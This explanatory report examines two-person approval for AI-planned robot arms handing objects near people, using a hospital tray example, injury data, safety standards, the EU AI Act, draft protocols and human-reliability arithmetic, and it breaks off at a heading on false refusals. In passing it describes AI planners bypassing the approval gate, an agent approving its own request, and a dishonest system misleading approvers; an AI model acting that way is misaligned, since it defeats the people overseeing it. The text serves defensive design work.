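# Two-person approval for robots that handle objects near people: reasons, design and failures

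## What a two-approver rule is and what it can protect against

A two-approver rule requires two different people to approve an action before a machine may carry it out. Banks and armed forces have long used similar rules to control what people do. In 2026, several developers wrote versions of the rule into proposed control software for robots that use an AI model to plan their movements. The rule is a natural fit for near-human manipulation, where a robot grips, moves or releases an object close enough to touch or strike somebody.

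A conventional factory robot repeats a program that an engineer has written and tested, so people decide once, before production starts, whether it should make a given movement. An AI-driven robot composes a new movement for each instruction, so somebody has to decide each time whether it should make that movement. They have to decide before the robot acts, because some actions, such as letting go of a tray over a patient, cannot be undone.

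### One request, from proposal to movement

A nurse might ask a robot arm on the other side of a hospital bed for a tray of instruments while a patient lies between them.

An AI planner, typically a language model connected to cameras, turns the instruction into a request, which is one proposed robot action with its object, place, limits and context. Here the request might be to lift the blue tray from the trolley, carry it over the patient's shins and release it into the nurse's hands, while staying below 0.25 metres per second and 50 newtons. Both limits come from a sample authorisation for an assembly arm in Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* (2026), a draft specification for AI systems that act physically.

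Software then classifies the risk. In SINT Protocol, an open-source gateway between AI agents and machines, the software first checks that the agent has permission for this kind of action and that the speed, force and location are within set limits. It then assigns the request to one of four tiers. Reading a sensor is in the lowest tier, and operating a gripper is in the third, which already requires review. If a sensor detects a person in the workspace, the request moves up one tier. The nurse's presence therefore moves the tray request to the top tier, which requires a human decision and lets the hospital require decisions from more than one person.

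The approvers are the people with authority to allow or refuse the request. Suppose one is a second nurse in the room and the other is a robot operator at a console down the corridor. The second nurse can see whether a drip line hangs in the arm's path and whether the colleague across the bed has both hands free. The operator can see the planned path and the tray's identity code. Either can stop the action by refusing.

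A gate, which is software between the planner and the motors, now checks that both approvals are genuine and that both concern this tray, this path and these limits. Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, proposes that each approver sign a digital fingerprint of the exact action, and that any failed check count as a refusal. The proposal covers AI agents in general, and its default allows 900 seconds between the first signature and the last. That may suit a bank transfer, but a nurse at a bedside may have walked away within those 15 minutes, so a gate for the hospital arm would need a window of seconds or would need to check the scene again just before releasing the action. Helixar Labs would have the robot go to a safe stop if the second answer never arrives.

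The controller, the low-level program that drives the joints, starts to move the arm only after the gate releases the action. Keeping the planner separate from the motors matters more than this order, because the two approvals protect nobody if the planner can reach the motors by another route. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) bases its design on that separation. Its governing layer is separate from the AI agent and keeps working during execution, so a person can still override an action that has already begun.

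### What can hurt someone, and how often it does

The arm can strike the nurse, drop the tray on the patient's legs, or clamp a hand between the tray and the bed rail. Clamping is often worse than a free blow because the hand cannot move away. Instruments fresh from a steriliser can burn, and an uncovered scalpel cuts at forces that would be harmless from a padded gripper. The arm can also hand over the wrong tray flawlessly, in which case the harm comes later, when someone uses it.

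Injury records cover blows and clamping fairly well but hardly cover wrong deliveries. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, the largest set of robot injury claims. In 301 claims (27.9%), an object or equipment struck the worker. In 165 (15.3%), the worker struck an object or equipment, and in 144 (13.4%), equipment caught or compressed the worker. Overexertion, for example from lifting robot parts, accounted for 20.6%, and slips, trips and falls for 10.6%. Most injuries were minor, and 85% of claims involved a week or less away from work. But six cases of permanent total disability made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

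More serious accidents show the same mechanisms. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analysed 77 accidents from 2015 to 2022 that US employers had reported as severe to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Fixed robots caused 54 of the accidents, and the injuries were mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mainly fractured legs and feet. A federal census counted 41 robot-related deaths at work from 1992 to 2017, and in 78% of them a robot moving under its own power struck the person. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include a more recent death, that of a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024.

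None of these sources estimates what share of the injuries an approval could have prevented. The Ohio narratives are at most three sentences long, which is hardly enough to support an estimate, but the claim categories allow a rough upper limit. It includes claims in which something struck or trapped the worker, and the 93 claims for exposure to harmful substances or conditions, a category that covers contact with hot objects. It excludes overexertion, falls and collisions that came from the worker's own movement. This gives 538 claims, half of the total.

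The true share is probably far below half. Welders filed more of the Ohio claims than any other occupation, and nobody would ask two people to approve every weld in a programmed cycle. In 202 claims, the robot had no power. Many of the fatal strikes in the federal census happened during maintenance, and OSHA's *Robotics* page describes a typical case: a worker entered a robot's working range to service it, and the robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole. Cutting the power would have saved the worker, but two approvers would very likely have allowed the robot's next movement because it was routine.

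These numbers also apply poorly to the hospital arm. Only 12 of the 1,076 claims came from healthcare and social assistance, and the data end in 2020, so they mostly describe machines running fixed programs. They contain few errors of the kind approvers would be there to catch, such as a planner picking the wrong tray or misjudging where the nurse is standing. The data are therefore not evidence for or against approval for AI-driven robots.

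### Approval and safety functions

The injury researchers mostly recommend engineering measures. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* recommends guards and collision avoidance that can detect a single hand or foot. These are safety functions, which are automatic protections, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, that work without human approval. They act while the arm is moving, whereas the approvers decide whether it should hand over a particular tray at all.

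Two-person approval and motor control work on very different timescales. Both approvers finish before the arm starts to move. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm then takes four seconds to cross a metre of bed, and in that time the nurse can lean in or the patient can raise a knee. The controller corrects the motors a thousand times a second or more, which is why Helixar Labs keeps authorisation out of that loop and places it at the planning stage. Human approval is slower than software checks, which on their own are quick enough to run fairly close to the motors. *SINT Protocol* (2026), the preprint on the gateway, reports tests in which 99% of checks took about 5 milliseconds or less.

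ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, sets out how the fast protections should work. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) says that the new edition took nearly eight years and includes requirements for robots that share a space with people. These were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. According to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions, the methods carried over are hand guiding (in which a person steers the arm directly), speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

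Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between robot and person, and the robot slows or stops before the person is too close for it to stop in time. The minimum distance is roughly what the person and the robot together cover while the robot reacts and brakes, plus a margin for sensor error. Suppose the nurse can move at 1.6 metres per second, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake evenly. The nurse covers 64 centimetres in that time and the arm about 6, so the arm must begin to stop when the nurse is still about 70 centimetres away, plus the margin for sensor error.

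A handover cannot work that way to the end, because the nurse has to take hold of the tray. For the last stretch the arm needs power and force limiting, which allows gentle contact. The designer restricts speed and force and pads hard edges so that any contact stays below the limit for that part of the body, which is higher for a hand than for a face. These limits assume blunt contact. A force of fifty newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, is tolerable through a padded gripper but dangerous through the edge of a blade.

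Neither part of the standard covers the hospital arm. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes medical and healthcare robots, and part 2 excludes medical uses and the healthcare of a person. The methods are still a sensible model for bedside use, but a hospital could not cite compliance with ISO 10218 as proof that the handover is safe.

Stopping can also be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems with physical bodies, notes that an immediate stop may suit a stationary arm but be unsafe for a robot holding something hot or fragile. For example, an arm that follows its safety function and freezes with a hot tray above a patient's legs creates a new hazard. It might be better for the arm to retreat to the trolley, and the approvers can at least check beforehand whether the request includes this.

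The table sets out how the work might divide for the tray.

| Hazard | What an approver could notice beforehand | What a safety function could do during the movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact | The nurse is facing away | Slow down, stop, cap the force |
| Clamping | The path runs close to the bed rail | Cap the force, back off after contact |
| Dropped tray | The nurse has no free hand | Hold on until the nurse's grip registers, if the gripper can sense it |
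| Hot or sharp object | A blade is uncovered | Little, unless sensors measure temperature or recognise blades |
| Wrong tray | The label does not match the procedure | Nothing, unless software checks the label |

Approval adds most in the bottom two rows because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* explains, dependable control cannot determine whether a goal is appropriate or whether anyone authorised it. For example, a controller will move a tray smoothly across the bed even if it is the wrong tray. In the top two rows approval is a weak supplement, and a hospital would do better to spend its money on a good proximity sensor than on a second approver.

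### Two reasons for a second person

The reasons given so far support having an approver, but a single approver can already block commands from a faulty or manipulated planner before they reach the motors. A second approver helps only when the first fails, which can happen in two ways that call for different designs.

The first approver may make a mistake. A nurse might glance at a tray, see that it is blue, and miss that it belongs to the next patient. A second approver helps if they are likely to notice what the first one missed. To do that, they need to check independently, without seeing or relying on the first approver's answer, and preferably from a different position or with different information. If each approver misses one bad request in ten and their misses are unrelated, both will miss one in a hundred. Approvers who share a screen, a training course and a busy shift will not come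 close to that independence.

A two-approver rule can also protect against a first approver who is compromised rather than inattentive. Someone may have stolen the operator's login or be threatening the operator, or the operator may want to do harm. The rule must therefore prevent any single person or stolen account from producing both approvals. Schrock requires different people with different signing keys, all distinct from whoever started the request, and checks the keys separately in case one device is behind two names. The draft lists remaining gaps: two approvers can collude, someone can coerce both, and one person may have enrolled under two identities.

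A design can satisfy one of these purposes and fail the other. Two nurses who each carefully check the tray at a terminal with one shared login may well catch a mistake, but a thief with that login can supply both approvals. Separate accounts and hardware keys would make the thief's job much harder. But if both nurses judge the tray from the same ten-second-old camera picture, both will approve the wrong thing in good faith. Engineers call a single fault that defeats both approvers a common-cause failure.

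The two purposes conflict over whether the second approver should see the first approver's decision. Schrock recommends that, when people approve high-value actions in sequence, each later approver see the earlier decisions. This makes it harder for a dishonest system to mislead approvers separately by showing each a different version of the request. But it also tells the second approver that a colleague has already said yes, which an independent check is meant to hide. One possible compromise is to record the second approver's judgement, then reveal the earlier decision before the gate releases anything.

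Protection against a stolen key also depends on the second approver's attention. When a thief supplies the first approval, the honest second approver is the only person really checking the request. Separate keys guarantee that a second person has to act, but not that this person reads the request. If the second approver approves without reading, one stolen key is enough for the attack to succeed.

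### From launch keys to robot arms

The best-known two-person rule guards nuclear weapons. In a US Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers compare the launch order with a sealed code from a safe that has two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. They then turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. The US Air Force also expects each member of such a pair to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. Banks apply a similar principle, called maker–checker, to money. One employee enters a payment and another must confirm it, which catches typing mistakes as well as theft. Neither precedent fits a robot exactly. A launch crew verifies that an order is genuine while others decide whether it is wise, but the people at the bedside must judge the action itself. The maker for the hospital arm is the AI planner rather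 than a person as in a bank, so copying maker–checker literally would leave only one human in the process, and a two-approver rule requires two.

For robots, the rule exists today mainly in proposals and open-source specifications. Helixar Labs requires two human confirmations only for its most dangerous class of actions, those that are both irreversible and potentially harmful, such as a surgical incision. Ordinary picking and placing ranks much lower on its scale. Its example of an arm heading for an occupied area requires one person's confirmation, so moving the tray across the bed would probably need only one approval. SINT Protocol makes approval by several people optional. Schrock's draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it as a standard.

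Some related controls already run on physical robots. RCAN's *Safety Architecture*, the documentation of an open robot protocol, describes such controls, including a gate that blocks an action when the AI model reports too little confidence in it. That gate is a software check, so it provides no evidence of how well two people would do. The robot projects have little to offer so far on the harder question of how two human approvers perform in front of a real robot arm. *SINT Protocol* lists the lack of real-robot validation among its limitations, and Helixar Labs still asks its readers how confirmation by two surgeons should work.

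## Written rules and specifications: when two people are required

Safety rules for robots often call for a second person but rarely require that person's approval before the robot moves. Usually the second person watches and is ready to stop the robot, or each worker has a device that keeps the robot still while they are within its reach. EU law requires two people to confirm some results from AI systems, but only results that identify a person. Most rules that require people to approve a robot's movement in advance come from software developers, who tend to require one approver or let whoever deploys the robot choose the number.

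### Watching a machine and keeping it switched off

Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Measures When Operting the Robot*, part of a manual for industrial robots, requires two people to work together. One teaches the robot by guiding it through positions it will later repeat, while the other monitors from the operation panel. One of them must be ready to press the emergency stop at any moment. The supervisor must be able to see the whole robot and have no other duties.

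The person at the panel interrupts a movement that has started to go wrong, rather than approving it beforehand, so they need time to react. Hyundai Robotics caps manual operation at 250 millimetres per second, the same as the limit for the hospital tray. At that speed, if the watcher takes one second to notice a problem and press the button, the arm travels 25 centimetres before it begins to brake. That is usually tolerable in a factory, where the manual requires people to stay outside the guard for most teaching. But a tray passing over a patient's shins may already be less than 25 centimetres away from them, so a watcher would be a poor substitute for someone who checks the path beforehand.

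Employers differ in how strictly they require someone to watch a robot. Microsoft tells its laboratories to consider a spotter "when appropriate". For mobile service robots without a defined travel path, it requires a user to escort the robot or keep it in direct sight, though that user can be the only person involved. The University of Illinois' *Robot Manipulator Safety Rules*, which the university appears to have since withdrawn, required a "safety-buddy" whenever a robot arm performed any autonomous function. This rule is the closest of these to the hospital case because it applied to autonomous movement in general. People also had to announce loudly that they were about to start the robot, but the buddy did not have to agree before the arm moved.

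An enabling device, usually a three-position switch on a hand-held controller, gives a person more direct control. The robot can move only while the person holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if they let go or squeeze harder, because a frightened person may do either. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, required that if several people in a robot cell were using enabling devices, the robot could move only while all of them held theirs in the middle position. The 2025 edition has replaced that text, so cell designers should take the exact requirement from there.

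With two people in the cell, the robot can move only while both consent by holding their switches. But each person consents only to being near a moving robot, and can hold the switch correctly while the robot picks up the wrong part. The number of people who must consent also depends on how many are exposed to the robot, so only one switch is needed when one person is in the cell. The method would work poorly at the bedside, where the nurse needs both hands for the tray and a sedated patient could not hold a switch.

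Group lockout protects several workers while a machine is off for servicing. Under the US federal lockout standard, 29 CFR 1910.147, each worker in a crew attaches a personal lock to a shared device when they start work and removes it when they finish. The shared device is often a box containing the key to the power switch, and nobody can reach the key until the last lock comes off. An employer may remove an absent worker's lock only after confirming that the worker has left the site and making reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows the lock has been removed before they resume work. Microsoft requires lockout when anyone enters a robot cell for maintenance, clearing a jam or housekeeping.

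Group lockout is safer than a two-approver rule when people are inattentive. A worker who forgets to remove their lock leaves the machine off, which delays production but hurts nobody, whereas an inattentive approver may press "approve" and let the machine run. Group lockout is therefore not evidence that two approvers would catch bad requests, even though both methods let one person keep a robot still.

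A robot waiting for approval could also be a hazard if people think it has stopped. In its manual, Hyundai Robotics lists several conditions in which a robot looks stopped. Workers may enter with care after an emergency stop, when drive power is off, but not while the robot is waiting for a signal from other equipment, when drive power is on. Hyundai Robotics warns that many accidents happen when people approach a robot they believe has stopped.

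An arm waiting for its second approval would probably also be motionless but powered. If the first nurse leans across the bed because the arm seems to have finished, the second approval could set it moving towards her. A hospital would need a clear signal that a request is pending, and a new check for people in the way before the gate lets the arm move.

### The two-person requirement in EU law

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act is much closer to a two-approver rule. It covers remote biometric identification, in which an AI system identifies someone from a distance, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

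The requirement is lighter in practice than it may sound. A recital, a passage that guides interpretation of the law, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and suggests that automatic log entries of the two separate verifications could be enough. Such entries would show that two people responded, but not that either looked carefully. If EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, the Act also allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could deprive someone of their liberty.

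The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for this category of systems to 2 December 2027. On that timetable nobody has to comply yet, and there is no experience of compliance for robot designers to learn from.

Article 14(5) does not cover robot manipulation, because moving an object is not identifying a person. It could still cover a system inside a robot. If the hospital arm scanned every face in the ward to identify the nurse, two people might have to confirm her identity before the hospital acted on the match, but neither would have to consider the arm's path or the contents of the tray. The article would not apply if the arm only checked that her face matched the badge she presented, because the Act excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone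 is who they claim to be.

The rest of Article 14 may well apply to a robot. It requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices that need outside assessment. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking), override the system and stop it. Article 14 sets no minimum number of overseers for this general duty, so one competent person might be enough. The hospital arm's classification depends partly on its intended purpose. An arm sold to assist in surgery is more likely to count as a medical device than one sold to carry supplies. The Omnibus moves the date when the high-risk rules start to apply to AI in such products from August 2027 to August 2028.

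Robot developers who cite the Act generally mean this broader duty. The SINT Protocol preprint cites Article 14(4)(e), which concerns the ability to intervene and stop a system. That provision is a reasonable basis for a stop control, but it doesn't legally require two approvers.

### SINT Protocol's four tiers

SINT Protocol sorts requests by how serious their physical consequences could be.

| Tier | Examples | Who decides |
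| --- | --- | --- |
| T0, observe | Read a sensor | Software, which logs the decision |
| T1, prepare | Save a waypoint, stage a plan | Software, which keeps an audit record |
| T2, act | Move a robot, operate a gripper | A reviewer |
| T3, commit | Enter a new environment, take an irreversible action | A person, with an optional quorum |

A quorum, or t-of-n rule, requires at least t of n listed approvers to agree. For the tray, a hospital might list the second nurse, the robot operator and the ward manager, and require any two to approve. The gateway holds T2 and T3 requests in an approval queue, and a request fails if someone refuses it or time runs out. But the developers mention a quorum only for T3, and even there one approver is enough unless the deployer chooses otherwise.

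SINT Protocol's documentation contains two versions of how the gateway works out that tier. In the written version, a person detected in the workspace adds one tier. Operating a gripper starts at T2, so the nurse's presence gives 2 + 1 = 3, and the request goes to T3. The documentation also gives a formula, which in shorter notation is:

Tier = max(B, H, A, E, N)

B is the starting tier. The other terms are adjustments for a person nearby (H), an AI agent with a low trust score or recent failures (A), a robot near a boundary or in unstructured surroundings (E), and an action unlike those already validated (N). The formula takes the largest value rather than the sum. If a person's presence gives H a value of 1, as "+1 tier" suggests, and nothing else is unusual, the result is max(2, 1, 0, 0, 0) = 2. The tray request then stays at T2, as it would even if all four adjustments applied.

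On this reading, detecting a person could raise a request only from T0 to T1. Software decides both, so detecting the nurse would never add a human to a decision that software would otherwise make alone. The developers probably intended something else. If H means the tier after the increase, its value for the gripper is 3, and max(2, 3, 0, 0, 0) gives T3, the same result as the written version.

Even under that interpretation, adding the adjustments and taking only the larger one give different results when two apply at once. Suppose an agent with recent failures asks to save a waypoint, a T1 action, while a person is nearby. Adding the two one-tier increases gives T3, where the deployer can require a quorum, while taking the larger gives only T2.

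The documentation included both versions in April 2026 and still did in November, and it doesn't make clear which one the software uses. By November, SINT Protocol also listed software tests for "bystander escalation" in a shipyard welding scenario, which suggests that some code responds to people nearby. But the project's roadmap for homes and hospitals labels its work on detecting occupancy "Not a production claim".

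Pkg Stats' *@pshkv/gate-policy-gateway*, a listing that reproduces the gateway package's documentation, describes five tiers, not four. Deployers write rules that assign actions to tiers, and one sample rule sends every "execute" action directly to T3 for human approval.

A hospital could resolve the matter by testing its own installation. The gateway returns a tier with each decision, so an engineer could submit the same gripper request with and without a person in the workspace and compare the tiers. Assigning every near-human gripper action to T3 by rule, with a quorum of two there, would be safer still because the outcome would not depend on how anyone reads the formula.

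The hospital would also need to check who counts as an approver. Glama's *sint__approve*, a directory entry for the command that approves a pending request, lists the request's ID as a required input and the approver's name as an optional one that defaults to "current agent". A deployment that accepted the name as proof of identity could record the AI agent as the approver of its own request. The developers seem to intend a stronger check in real use, since SINT Protocol's production settings include human operators' public keys, which would let the gateway verify their signatures. The hospital should still try to approve one request twice from the same account and confirm that the quorum rejects the second attempt.

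*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure (2026)* describes a stricter arrangement, in which AI software agents that work with infrastructure systems cannot start an approval process that involves several people. Under this rule, the hospital's planner could suggest moving the tray, but a person would have to file the request. That would add a step to every handover, but it would also prevent a faulty planner from flooding the approvers with requests.

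The SINT Protocol preprint also lists as a risk the burden on operators when many requests are escalated. In a hospital ward, for example, somebody is nearly always near the bed, so a rule that adds a tier whenever a person is present would send almost every gripper action to T3.

The preprint lists two more limitations besides operator burden and the lack of real-robot validation. The thresholds for detecting drift in an agent's behaviour are rules of thumb. The design also lacks formal verification by machine, meaning that no computer has checked a proof that it has the properties its developers describe, such as that no agent action ever bypasses the gateway. The project's reported hundreds of software tests are useful evidence that the program behaves as its developers expect, but they can't establish that a particular robot has no other route to its motors.

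### RCAN's single approver

RCAN's *Physical AI Safety. At the protocol layer* gives a sample configuration that requires human authorisation for every manipulation command, because the robot will touch its surroundings. Only one person needs to sign, but that person must have a sufficiently senior role. Until they sign, the command stays pending, and the AI agent cannot proceed, send the command again or promote itself to a more senior role.

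The safety page requires an approver to have the role of "owner" or higher, but RCAN removed that role in version 2.1 and converted owners to administrators. Under RCAN's older rules, owners could also change the robot's configuration, where the approval requirement is set. If administrators kept that power, anyone who could approve a movement could also turn off the requirement, and a thief would need only one stolen account to do either.

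This arrangement also suits the hospital poorly. An ordinary operator can command the arm but can't approve a pending action, so the hospital would have to make its bedside nurses administrators or leave approval to a technician who may not see the drip line. A better design would separate permission to approve a movement from permission to change the rules.

RCAN lets deployers require proof that a human operator is physically close before certain approvals, a feature that a plain quorum lacks. A robot produces this proof as a signed, time-stamped record, using a camera, a proximity sensor or an external beacon. RCAN suggests operating theatres as one place to use it. For the tray, this requirement would prevent the operator down the corridor from approving alone. It would also obstruct a distant thief who had stolen a nurse's key, unless the thief had also taken over the robot that produces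 the proof.

However, a nurse near the bed could satisfy the sensor while facing a monitor across the room. Proof of presence also does not guard against mistakes the nurse makes while looking straight at the tray. A hospital worried about both distance and error could require two approvers and proof of presence from one of them. The other could check the tray's identity code and planned path from the console.

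RCAN can also generate several signatures for a command that only one person has authorised. RCAN's *Command Delegation and Chain of Custody* requires proof of human authorisation before one robot can command another, and limits the chain to four links. Each robot that passes the command on adds a signed record. A command that reaches the hospital arm through two other robots may therefore seem to have several approvals when only one person made a decision, so a gate that counts approvals has to count people rather than signatures.

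*RCAN's Consent Wire Protocol* brings in another person when one robot requests control of someone else's. That person receives a notification and approves access through an app, and the first robot can then send commands. But the approval covers control access as a whole, so it could permit dangerous movements as well as harmless ones.

The approval requirement is optional. In a sample check published with RCAN version 1.2, a robot with no human approval gates passes level 2 with a warning. A hospital buyer should therefore ask which actions wait for approval, because an RCAN compliance label wouldn't show this. RCAN's developers also say their approval gate satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act, which goes too far. The gate lets someone intervene, but under the law that person should also understand the system and resist automation bias, which no gate can guarantee.

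### Comparing the rules

*LAP (2026)*, a protocol for AI agents that run laboratory instruments, ties a single approval to one instrument, one operation and one exact set of parameters, and the instrument accepts it only once. In some respects this protects better than two vague approvals would. If two nurses both approve "move the tray", one may picture a path around the foot of the bed and the other a path over the patient, so they have not both approved the movement the arm makes. A two-approver rule therefore needs the same precision.

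Helixar Labs is unusual in requiring two human confirmations, though only for its most dangerous class of actions. Schrock's proposal, which reached its fifth version in September 2026, specifies how software should count approvals from several people. The deployer still decides which robot actions need them.

| Rule | Role of the second person | What that person can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-person teaching of an industrial robot | Watches | Stop a movement that goes wrong |
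| Safety-buddy for an autonomous arm | Watches | Stop it or call out |
| Enabling device for each person in a cell | Protects themselves | Keep the robot still by letting go |
| Group lockout | Protects themselves | Keep the power off |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Authorises | Block action on a biometric match |
| Helixar Labs' most dangerous class | Authorises | Block the robot's action |
| SINT Protocol, T3 with a quorum of two | Authorises, if the deployer chooses | Block the robot's action |
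| RCAN's manipulation gate | None required | Not applicable |

Few rules for ordinary machinery require two people to approve an action. This is weak evidence against requiring it for AI-driven robots, because ordinary machines mostly repeat programs that engineers have already tested.

Recent specifications include such rules, but this does not show that the rules work either. The specifications are good evidence of what their developers intended and how a request should move through the software, but they contain no count of how many dangerous or acceptable requests a second approver blocked. RCAN's developers are still measuring how long their human approval gate takes on real hardware, and even complete timings would not show whether the person made the right decision.

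Finding out whether two approvers work better than one would take an experiment with people. Researchers could have nurses and operators review a long series of handover requests for a real robot arm with its motors disabled, and hide known faults in some of the requests, such as a wrong tray or a path through a drip line. They could then compare one approver with two by counting the faults missed and the acceptable handovers refused.

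## Calculations: how much a second approver can reduce error

Nobody can say how many dangerous requests two approvers would miss at a real robot arm until somebody runs such an experiment. Probability calculations can still show how much a second approver could help and what would reduce that benefit.

Suppose the hospital arm's planner produces 1,000 unsafe requests over its lifetime, such as to move the wrong tray or to follow a path through a drip line. A nurse who approves alone misses one in ten, an assumed rate, so she wrongly approves 100. The hospital then adds a robot operator who also misses one in ten, independently of her. Of the 100 requests she wrongly approved, the operator misses 10 and refuses the other 90.

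If each approver misses an unsafe request with probability p, and the misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². Engineers use the same calculation for duplicate machine parts. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that people violate the independence assumption. Two people who know they share a check can affect each other's work, unlike two valves in separate pipes.

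### When both approvers miss the same things

Suppose the operator can see that the nurse has approved, and on one request in seven he approves because she did. On the other six he checks the request himself. Of the 100 unsafe requests she missed, he copies her on about 14 and misses them all. He checks the remaining 86 and misses about 9. Together they let through about 23 unsafe requests instead of 10.

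If a is the share of requests on which he copies her, his chance of missing a request that she has already missed is:

a + (1 − a) × p

The best-known formulas for dependence, the degree to which one checker's miss makes the other's more likely, have the same structure. They come from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a method for estimating human error in nuclear power plants. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) defined five levels of dependence, and the formulas stayed the same in the final edition of 1983. Copying is one way to reach a given level, but anything else that makes the misses coincide equally often has the same effect on the total.

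| Dependence | a | Second approver's miss probability after the first has missed | Value for p = 0.1 | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | p | 0.10 | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.145 | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.23 | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + p)/2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Dependence matters more as the approvers get better. If each misses 1 unsafe request in 100, two independent approvers miss 1 in 10,000. Low dependence raises that to about 6 in 10,000, and high dependence to about 50. However careful the approvers are, adding the second cannot cut misses by more than a factor of 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate or 2 at high. A hospital that trains both approvers harder without making them less dependent will therefore reduce misses by much less than p² implies.

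Swain and Guttmann considered zero dependence between a worker and the person checking that work "most unusual". They also thought complete dependence unlikely, which leaves the three levels in between. When analysts cannot decide between two levels, their handbook advises assuming the higher one. A hospital unsure whether dependence is moderate or high would therefore plan for 5.5% rather than 2.3%.

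### Why the percentages are only rough

The formulas are based on expert judgement rather than data. Swain and Guttmann called the results "interim values" and chose them because they gave believable answers for nuclear plants. They had first tried roughly equal steps between zero and complete dependence, with low dependence a quarter of the way along, but dropped this because it made even low dependence look too damaging. Under that earlier scheme, two approvers with low dependence who each miss 10% of unsafe requests would both miss 3.3% of them, instead of 1.5%.

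Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts have used the equations unchanged for over four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them. Ahn, Heo and colleagues add in *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis* that most later methods grew out of THERP and have their own limitations, including experts' subjectivity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has moved away from the five levels. Analysts who use its newer method, IDHEAS-DEP, consider whether two actions are linked by function, timing, personnel, location or procedure.

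Yang and Park tried to measure a directly. Using records of students starting up a simulated nuclear plant, they counted how often a student who failed the earlier step in a pair also failed the later one. Their estimates of a ran from 20% to 100%, well above THERP's low and moderate levels. But the samples were tiny, and one of the 100% estimates comes from a single student who failed both steps. The study also measured dependence between two actions by one person, which is probably stronger than dependence between two people, so it is poor evidence for any particular value of a at the bedside.

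A hospital could use the same method on its own approvers. Suppose it plants 200 faults in test requests. The nurse misses 20 of them, and the operator, who misses 10% overall, misses 5 of those 20. Then:

a = (0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.17

That is slightly above moderate dependence, but 5 out of 20 is a small sample. The operator's true miss rate on those requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%, which puts a anywhere from almost zero to about 0.4. A useful estimate would require many hundreds of planted faults, and even more if the approvers are good, because only the faults that the first approver misses can be used to estimate dependence.

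### What the hospital's approvers share

Swain and Guttmann expected dependence to rise when people have similar training, status and responsibilities, and when their tasks are close together in time and space. Two nurses from the same ward who approve a tray seconds apart at the same terminal meet all of these conditions.

A shared camera view may weaken the second check the most. Suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 unsafe requests the danger is out of the camera's sight, such as a drip line behind the bed rail. Two approvers who rely on the camera both miss all 50. If each also misses 50 of the other 950 through independent lapses, each still misses 100 in total, the same 10% as before. They both miss about 53 requests, the 50 with hidden dangers and about 3 others. This joint miss rate of 5.3% is close to the 5.5% for high dependence in THERP.

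An AI-written summary can be worse than a blocked camera because it can repeat the planner's mistake. If the planner mistakes the next patient's tray for the right one, the summary will probably call it the right tray too. Swain and Guttmann describe a similar problem with a tax firm that prepares a return from a customer's records. The firm can correct the customer's arithmetic but has nothing to check a believable false expense against. Approvers who read only the summary also have nothing to check it against, so their dependence on the planner's error is complete.

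The tax example also shows why a repeated check may help with one kind of error and not another. Someone who adds a column of figures twice from top to bottom is likely to repeat a slip, but less likely to if the second addition goes from bottom to top. Waiting a day makes the two additions practically independent. But someone who misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it the same way the next day. Shared training can lead two approvers to make the same misreading. If a course taught both of them that a green outline on the screen means a clear path, when it means only that the arm can reach the target, a pause between their checks will not help.

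Hiding the first approver's answer from the second removes one source of dependence. *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), a review of research by the consultancy Human Reliability, distinguishes independent checks from primed ones, in which the first checker passes on information that can bias the second. Priming does the most harm when the better checker goes second. Suppose the operator misses 20% of unsafe requests and the nurse misses 5%. The operator goes first and approves 200 of the 1,000 unsafe requests. If the nurse copies half of those approvals without looking, she lets through that 100 plus 5 of the 100 she examines. Together they miss 105, whereas the nurse alone would have missed 50.

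With the answers hidden, 10 of 1,000 unsafe requests would get past both of the same two people, provided that their misses were otherwise unrelated. Even with hidden answers, misses are seldom unrelated, because some requests are harder than others for everyone. Suppose half of the unsafe requests are obvious, with a 1% miss rate, and half are subtle, with a 19% miss rate. Each approver still misses 10% on average, but 1.8% of unsafe requests get past both, rather than 1%, even if the approvers have never met.

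### The price in false refusals

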